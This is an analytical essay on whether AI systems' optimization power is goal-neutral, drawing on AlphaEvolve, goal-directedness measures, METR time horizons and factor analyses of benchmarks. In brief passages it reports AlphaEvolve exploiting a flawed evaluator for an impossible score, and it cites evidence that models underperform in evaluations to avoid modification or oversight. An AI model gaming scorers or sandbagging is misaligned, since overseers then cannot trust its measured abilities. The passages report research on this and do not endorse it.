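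A comparison with the best known result also depends on how good that result was. The two objectives about sums and differences concern the same objects and are nearly opposite. Without hints, AlphaEvolve beat the record for one and missed the record for the other. The record it beat came from a set of just 17 integers, while the one it missed came from a construction in many dimensions, so AlphaEvolve may have been equally good at both objectives and faced a weaker record in one.

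*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so this kind of success doesn't depend on one company's software.

### The user's contribution

Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem for AlphaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts in various subjects spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. The difference is understandable, because most of Georgiev and colleagues' 67 problems came from the mathematical literature with a quantity to maximize or minimize, while a scientist may discover what she wants only after seeing some bad answers. AlphaEvolve can take on a new goal without retraining, but somebody still has to turn that goal into a program.

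Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. In one problem, it had to find a small set of points in a q-by-q grid that met a geometric condition. Without hints, its sets left out roughly q log q of the q² points. After the researchers told it that a set could leave out about q^1.5 points, it eventually found such sets. For q = 10,201, that means leaving out about a million points instead of about a hundred thousand, ignoring constant factors.

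Some hints contained more of the solution. On a problem about sets of integers whose differences cover a long range, AlphaEvolve could not beat the record of 2.6571 (lower is better) by itself, but it reached 2.6390 after the researchers gave it code for a known construction. Part of the optimization power in that result came from the people who wrote the code. A fair comparison between goals would therefore have to give the system equal help with each.

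A mistake in the evaluator can also make a strong optimizer look weak. In one problem, the researchers wanted networks with as few triangles as possible at every density of connections. Their evaluator joined 100 results with straight lines and measured the area underneath. AlphaEvolve placed the results so that the lines passed through combinations of density and triangle count that no network can achieve, which gave it a better score than the true optimum. After the researchers corrected the evaluator, AlphaEvolve approached the right answer.

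### How much of the space of goals the problems cover

The 67 problems are a narrow sample of possible goals. In most of them, the goal is to find an object that makes some number as large or as small as possible, and a program can check each attempt. Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggles when the score doesn't improve smoothly on the way to a solution. They also found it good at combining standard ideas in new ways but probably unsuited to problems that need deep new insights.

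Newer systems have achieved goals well beyond the range of AlphaEvolve's successes. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), versions of GPT-5 solved many open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and OpenAI's Astra model disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture. But these results come from mathematics, which has a vast literature and broad agreement on what counts as success, so they provide little evidence about a goal such as running a school well.

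Researchers used two problems to test whether AlphaEvolve needs to be told what it is working on. For the problem about triangles, they asked only for 100 lists of numbers and didn't explain what the score measured. In another run, they said only that the hidden score was related to number theory. AlphaEvolve identified the well-known Möbius function as important and reached a score of 0.938. The best known result by the same method is above 0.992. The scores conveyed much of the goal, although the model still relied on mathematics it had learned in training. A matched run in which the researchers named the problem would show how much withholding this information affected the score.

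The sequences of +1s and −1s would allow a more exact test. Researchers could choose a secret random sequence and have the evaluator multiply each candidate by it, term by term, before calculating the score. Exactly as many candidates would reach each score as before. Flipping the sign of one term would change the score by the same amount as flipping that term in the corresponding candidate for the original problem. The two goals would therefore be equally difficult by Yudkowsky's measure, and equally difficult for a search that only flips signs.

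But good answers to the disguised problem would look random, so the model couldn't use its knowledge of useful patterns unless it worked out the secret sequence. The drop in performance would measure how much of AlphaEvolve's power depends on the goal having patterns it can recognize or describe briefly.

### Using an ability for a given goal

AlphaEvolve's results don't separate what a system can do from how fully it uses that ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the second. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

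goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result its abilities permit − random result)

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, whose heights vary between 5 and 10 centimeters. Random choices give an average of 15 centimeters. If the model's ability to measure blocks would allow an average of 16.8 but its towers average 16.2, it scores (16.2 − 15) ÷ (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

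To estimate how well a model could perform given its abilities, the researchers first tested it on separate parts of the task, such as estimating the height of one block from noisy measurements. They then simulated a system that made the same errors but carried out every part of the task. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks, with 3, 4 and 5 blocks and 30 runs of each.

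| Task | What the model had to do | Use of abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Most models fell clearly short |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two nearly equal towers | Several models scored about 1 |
| Plan and execute | Divide the blocks and build the towers despite distractions and random errors | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high |
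| Combined | Measure the blocks, then plan and build two nearly equal towers | Most models fell clearly short |

The gap therefore varied with the task, and it was most consistent when the model had to measure blocks first. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but went ahead without doing so.

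Models took about as many measurements whether they were going to build one tall tower or two equal ones. This is close to a controlled comparison between goals, because the blocks and the measuring method were the same. Models seem to have fallen short because they had to measure as one step in a longer task, whichever goal the measurements served. The length of the conversation doesn't fully explain this, since models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation.

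The models' ranking was also roughly the same on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues suggest that goal-directedness may be a fairly stable property of each model. But all the tasks involved blocks, and the researchers say a convincing test would need hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. The eight models are also old now. The researchers tried models that reason at length before acting, but these often invented the environment's responses, which made systematic testing difficult.

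Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them somewhat worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its abilities.

The measure can't show why a model holds back. Developers may have trained it to finish quickly or keep its answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also cites evidence that models sometimes underperform in evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. If a model also did this in the short tests, it would appear less capable than it is, and its goal-directedness score would be too high.

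### Time horizons in different domains

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure from software and research tasks to other domains, mostly using published benchmark scores. Leaving out an adjustment for lucky guesses, the underlying model is

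log-odds of success = β × log₂(time horizon ÷ task length)

β shows how strongly success depends on length. METR's average for its own tasks was about 0.6, which means that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would then complete about 35% of 200-minute tasks.

| Domain | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, programming contests, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
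| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

The best models of 2025 were thus much more capable in some domains than in others, but horizons grew at similar rates in most domains. Two horizons that double equally often keep the same ratio. If one is 50 times as long as the other and both double every four months, the shorter one will take about 23 months to reach the longer one's present level. METR likewise put computer use about two years behind the intellectual domains.

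METR (2026) revised its software measurements in January and found the same long-term doubling time of 196 days when it combined them with its older figures. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which has METR's current estimates, still reports similar trends but different levels in other domains. The levels in the table are out of date, but the comparison between domains is still useful.

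However, a model can pursue the same goal in different domains. To rename 500 files, it could type one command or click through 500 menus, and it might succeed with the command but fail with the mouse. METR cites a finding that inaccurate clicks caused 75% of the failures on OSWorld, a test of computer use. That weakness in perceiving and acting would hurt the model's performance on almost any goal it pursued through a screen.

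Human working time is also an imperfect standard of difficulty. It is independent of the tested model's performance, as a test of goal-neutrality requires, but it depends on what people find easy. Epoch AI points out that people took a median of about 112 seconds on OSWorld tasks that the best models of the time often failed, while models could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. A difference in horizons may therefore reflect human strengths as much as a model's weaknesses.

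The similar trends are consistent with a general ability that improves in every domain at once, and correlations across benchmarks also support this. But developers could also have improved models in each domain separately. METR warns that benchmark tasks are almost always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to improve models on them through reinforcement learning. It also had little data on domains where models do badly, so progress could be slower in domains it didn't measure.

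### Goal, difficulty or feedback?

Better feedback can improve results even when the desired outcome stays the same. One problem given to AlphaEvolve was to arrange seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width so that they all touched one another. An evaluator could count how many of the 21 pairs touch, but then two cylinders that almost touch would score no better than two that are far apart. Georgiev and colleagues instead scored how far each pair was from touching. This gives the best score to the same arrangements but ranks the imperfect ones in a way that guides the search toward a solution. It made the search faster and more successful, and AlphaEvolve found a nearly exact solution in two hours.

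The size of a problem mattered too. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials whose coefficients are all +1 or −1, either to maximize the polynomial's smallest value on a certain circle or to minimize its largest value there. For both goals, the results looked comparable to some earlier ones up to a degree of about 40 and got worse at higher degrees.

The effect of familiarity is harder to separate from the effect of difficulty. When the researchers asked for the function that gives the best constant in the Hausdorff–Young inequality, a famous result in analysis, the language model recognized the problem and guessed the answer within two rounds. It didn't seem to recognize the Hardy–Littlewood inequality in the form they used, and the search reached 1.508, below the best possible value of about 1.568. But the second problem is also harder, because the obvious functions to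 try first don't work. The drop in GPT-4's accuracy on base-9 addition, described earlier, is better evidence that familiarity matters, because adding in base 9 is about as difficult as adding in base 10.

For familiar goals that a program can score, these studies support difficulty and feedback more than the goal itself as the explanation for uneven performance. When only the goal changed and the objects stayed the same, as with the towers and polynomials, performance followed much the same pattern. The evidence is limited because the researchers didn't design these comparisons to test goal-neutrality, and people had already thought of all the goals.

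In practice, the feedback available to a system depends on its goal. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check the answers, and users can later check the model's programs the same way. Someone who wants a good policy for the next 30 years can't offer comparable feedback during training or use. A system might therefore do worse at that goal than at an equally difficult programming task, even if it would do equally well at both with equally good feedback.

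## Does a general factor in capability scores show goal-neutral power?

AI models that beat their rivals on one benchmark, such as contest mathematics, usually beat them on others, such as programming and science questions. People often take this as evidence of a single general ability. If that ability served any goal a system had, it would be goal-neutral optimization power. The methods for studying such patterns come from psychology, where researchers have disagreed for more than a century about what the patterns mean.

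### From a table of scores to a general factor

Suppose four models take three tests and get these percentages.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 90 |

Models that score higher on one test tend to score higher on the others. A correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1. Here the correlation is 0.89 between mathematics and programming, 0.84 between mathematics and history, and 0.53 between programming and history. When all the correlations in a set of tests are positive, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold.

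To summarize the table, a researcher rescales each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then looks for the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component. In the example it accounts for 84% of the total variance, so a single number for each model captures most of the differences between them. If every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, then

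share of the first component = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

Ten unrelated tests give 10%, and ten tests that all correlate at 0.5 give 55%.

Factor analysis is a related method that separates the variation tests share from the variation specific to each test. A general factor is a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis, which keeps only factors that explain more variation than those found in random data of the same size.

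### What researchers found in language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) covers early models, including several versions of GPT-3. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) uses scores from a public leaderboard, and *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) focuses mainly on base models. Three studies from 2026 cover newer models: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer) and *One Capability or Many* (Zhu).

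| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor: 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | First component: nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Single factor: 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component: 90% |
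| Zhu | 96 | 12 | First component: 79% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because components and factors divide the variance differently, but most are well above the 40 to 50% that Ilić and Gignac give for people.

Part of that difference comes from the tests. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 scores came from one collection of multiple-choice questions, and three of those nine scores, all measuring factual knowledge, correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. Many of the tests also had hundreds of questions, which makes scores more reliable and so raises correlations. The average correlation was 0.73 for all 12 tests, but 0.63 for those with 52 questions or fewer. The researchers had planned to fit a model with four separate abilities under a general one, but it gave impossible results, so they used a model with a general factor and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading.

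Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. They had only slightly more models than tests, and they acknowledge that their solution fit the data poorly. The three factors were positively correlated, and a general factor could explain the correlations. Zhu cites another study that found eight factors and points out that the number depends on the rule for deciding how many to keep. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results to data that don't meet the preconditions for this kind of analysis, one of which is that the tests cover most of the relevant aspects of ability.

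Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as models have specialized. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for models released after September 2024. But the later group contained only four models, which can differ along at most three dimensions, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

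Krakauer also removed the first component from five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as a sign of specialization hidden under the general factor, but removing the component would produce most of the negative correlation even without specialization. The component weights the five tests almost equally, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, and five equally variable numbers that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The positive correlations are better evidence of specialization, such as those between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between school word problems and programming (0.53).

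Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, used a wider range of benchmarks, and its first component explained only about half the variance. A second component was borderline significant under parallel analysis. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks that involve acting on a computer but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is where the name "Claudiness" comes from.

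Zhu asked the more practical question of how well one number predicts a held-out score. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that use tools. For each of the four, Zhu predicted models' scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The advantage of three factors disappeared with decision-tree methods, though those were less accurate overall. One number thus accounts for most of the variation in these models' scores on these tests.

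### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, assigns each model a number of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Few models have taken all of them, so the index works like an educational test that compares students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model m and a benchmark b:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

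C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A program estimates all these numbers together from the scores alone. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145 but different slopes. A model with a capability score of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

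Each model has only one C, so a model with a higher C should do better on every benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write that a single number can't cleanly capture capability. They chose it for simplicity and then checked how well it worked. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variance on average. Some of its errors had a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that requires interpreting images, and some Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialized model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

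The formula has the right form for a goal-neutral measure. If each b were a goal instead of a benchmark, C would be the system's power, D would be the goal's difficulty, and C would stay the same when the goal changed. But the index estimates D from the models' own scores. If every model lost half its ability whenever its goal was unfamiliar, the index would assign a higher D to the benchmarks with unfamiliar goals and leave each model's C roughly unchanged. A good fit therefore can't show that power is goal-neutral unless D is estimated independently of these scores.

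The units of C are also partly a matter of choice. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. It would therefore be hard to say what share of the system's power a 10-point drop between two goals represents.

### Three explanations from human psychology

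Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests were positively correlated. He proposed that a single underlying variable caused this, and called it g, for general intelligence. Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric g", a regularity in test scores, from "psychological g", a real capacity that produces the regularity. Finding a large first component in the scores establishes only psychometric g.

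Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose people have 100 small abilities, all independent and equally variable, and each of ten tests draws on 50 of them at random. A person's score on a test is the sum of the abilities it uses. Two tests have 25 abilities in common on average, so

average correlation = 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5

share of the first component ≈ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 55%

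These figures are close to those for people, yet the example has no common cause. The chance that all ten tests use a particular ability is 1 in 1,024, so about nine times out of ten, no ability is used in every test.

The example also works for language models. If each test used 79 of the 100 abilities, the correlations would average 0.79, which is the average in Zhu's data. With 12 tests, the first component would explain about 81% of the variance, close to the 79% that Zhu found.

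Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, called mutualism, in 2006. Abilities that begin unrelated may become correlated because they help each other grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary learns more from books about how to reason, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of new words. In a simple version with two abilities, x and y, each settles at its own limit plus a fraction m of the other:

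x = a + m·y

y = b + m·x

If the limits a and b are unrelated and equally variable, the correlation between x and y is 2m ÷ (1 + m²). Even when m is only 0.25, the correlation is 0.47.

How much an improvement would help with a new goal depends on which explanation is right. If Spearman is right, raising g should help with any goal that depends on it. In Thomson's example, an improvement helps only to the extent that the new goal uses the same small abilities. If someone raised each of the 50 abilities behind one test by a point, that test's score would rise by 50 points and another test's by about 25, but performance on a goal that used none of them would not change. Under mutualism, improving one ability helps improve others while they are still developing, but this may no longer happen once a system has stopped learning.

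All three explanations can produce the same table of scores, so researchers would have to intervene to tell them apart. For example, they could train copies of a model on one subject and see which other scores rose. But even if the results supported Spearman's explanation, they would show only that one capacity serves the goals in the tests.

### Causes specific to models

Language models' scores on different tests also have common causes that developers can partly measure, such as model size. Within families of similarly built models, Ruan and colleagues found that the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters. Zhu reports that when *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) removed the effect of size, the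 average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

A larger network might score higher because it runs one general reasoning process better, or because it has room for more separate skills. Scores would rise together in both cases, but only the general process would resemble Spearman's g.

Release date has a similar effect, because newer models are better at almost everything. Krakauer found that a straight-line trend over time accounted for 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Two tests with those trends would have a correlation of √(0.47 × 0.72), or about 0.58, even if their scores were unrelated among models of the same age. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and warns that correlations tend to be higher when the models span many years.

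Removing the trend weakens the general factor but doesn't eliminate it. In Krakauer's data, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share of the variation the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few models the true effect could be anything from a small rise to a drop of 33 points. Zhu points out that the trend includes real progress, since later models have better data and training methods. Subtracting it may remove some of the general ability researchers are looking for.

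Developers' choices are another common cause. Krakauer notes that models learn from overlapping collections of text and that laboratories optimize for known benchmarks. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would look much the same in benchmark data. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them all. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics.

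The difference matters a lot for unfamiliar goals. In the deep world, a system might be good at a goal that no developer had considered. In the contingent world, nobody would have paid to develop the necessary skills, so the system would have only those that happened to carry over from other work. Most real systems are probably somewhere between the two.

### Why even a perfect general factor would not be enough

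The tests in these studies cover many subjects, but nearly all of them give high scores for outcomes a human user would want, such as a correct answer, a working program or a completed customer request. None of the usual benchmarks gives a model a higher score for losing at chess or for finding the slowest correct program. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are "diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated, and widely used". Those criteria are sensible for an index of useful capability, but they exclude most goals that nobody would pay for. Changing how the goals are weighted can't correct this, because the excluded goals have no scores.

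One partial exception is the language-modeling tests in Burnell and colleagues' data. These measure how accurately a model predicts ordinary text, which is the goal of pretraining, while most of the other tests measure whether it gives the answer a user wants. The language-modeling tests formed their own factor. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score lower on that factor (a correlation of −0.50) and higher on reasoning (0.44). We would expect this pattern if training for one goal reduced performance on another. But the correlations come from 29 models that differed in many other ways, and nobody had tried to get the instruction-following models to go back to predicting text as well as they could.

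A factor analysis could also miss a large loss of power. Suppose a researcher gives three models a familiar goal and an unfamiliar one, matched for difficulty.

| Model | Familiar goal | Unfamiliar goal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 2 bits |
| B | 20 bits | 4 bits |
| C | 30 bits | 6 bits |

The correlation is exactly 1 and the first component explains all the variance, yet every model has lost 80% of its optimization power. The analysis does not detect this loss because it first rescales each column to have the same average and variance. Correlations show whether the same models score higher across goals, but goal-neutrality requires each model to do equally well on every goal.

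Models can also be goal-neutral without their scores showing a general factor. Suppose three models all scored about 20 bits on every goal, with small random differences. All three would be goal-neutral over those goals, but their scores would be almost uncorrelated, so no general factor would appear. A general factor is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for goal-neutral power.

### Scores that would bear on the question

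Researchers could learn more by giving many models the same tasks with different goals and scoring how well each model achieves each goal. Each model would receive a full description of the goal, so that its score didn't also depend on how well it guessed what the researchers wanted. At least three kinds of goal would be useful.

Inverting a goal means aiming for the opposite of the usual result. Winogrande, one of the tests that Ilić and Gignac used, has two possible answers to each question, so getting every question wrong is exactly as hard as getting every question right. Most multiple-choice tests need an adjustment because they have more wrong options than right ones. With four options, a right answer is worth 2 bits by Yudkowsky's measure, but a deliberately wrong one is worth only about 0.4. Inversion is also too easy in question-answering, since a model that knows the right answer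 can pick another. A game in which both players try to lose would be a better test, because each would have to plan for an outcome it normally avoids.

An arbitrary goal has no pattern behind it. In a block-moving puzzle, for example, a computer could draw the target arrangement at random. An unfamiliar goal has a short description but rarely appears in human writing. One example is writing a correct sorting program that uses every letter of the alphabet equally often. In each case, researchers would need to match difficulty without using the models' scores, as in the Sokoban experiment proposed earlier.

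They would then compare both the average scores, in bits, and the ranking of the models.

| Average score on new goals | Ranking of models | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | About the same | Power is close to neutral over these goals |
| Much lower | About the same | The models share a general ability, but part of their power depends on familiar goals |
| About the same | Very different | Different models suit different goals, and the differences cancel out in the average |
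| Much lower | Very different | Most of the power behind the usual scores is specific to familiar goals |

Even for the first row, researchers would need to check each model's results, because a model's gains on some goals could offset its losses on others. They would also need to investigate low scores. Developers train models to be helpful and accurate, so a model told to answer wrongly might refuse or answer correctly out of habit. Researchers could ask it to restate the goal, examine its attempts, and repeat the test after a small amount of fine-tuning. If its score recovered after fine-tuning, the model had the ability but lacked run-time independence for that goal.

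Comparing the three kinds of goal would help explain any loss. An inverted goal uses the same concepts as the original, so a model that did badly on inverted goals would probably lack practice in pursuing them. If it did well on inverted goals but badly on unfamiliar ones, it would more likely lack the necessary concepts or skills. A loss only on arbitrary goals would do less to weaken most arguments about AI risk, since few people would want to pursue such goals.

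Researchers could also use Zhu's method here, predicting scores on the new goals from scores on ordinary benchmarks and comparing the accuracy with the 77% that a simple average achieved for professional tasks. They should hold back all the new goals at once. Zhu held back one professional benchmark at a time, so the prediction could draw on the other three, and notes that holding back all four would have been a sharper test.

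The base-9 addition problems were a small step in this direction, and they show why both comparisons are necessary. If every model lost a similar share of its accuracy in base 9, base-9 and base-10 accuracy would still be strongly correlated across models.

Epoch AI similarly proposes finding an unusual benchmark that models haven't seen in training and checking whether its scores follow the general dimension. Outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. They can partly avoid this problem by generating goals at random after training has ended. They would need new goals for each generation of models, because developers could train on any goal that had become a popular benchmark.
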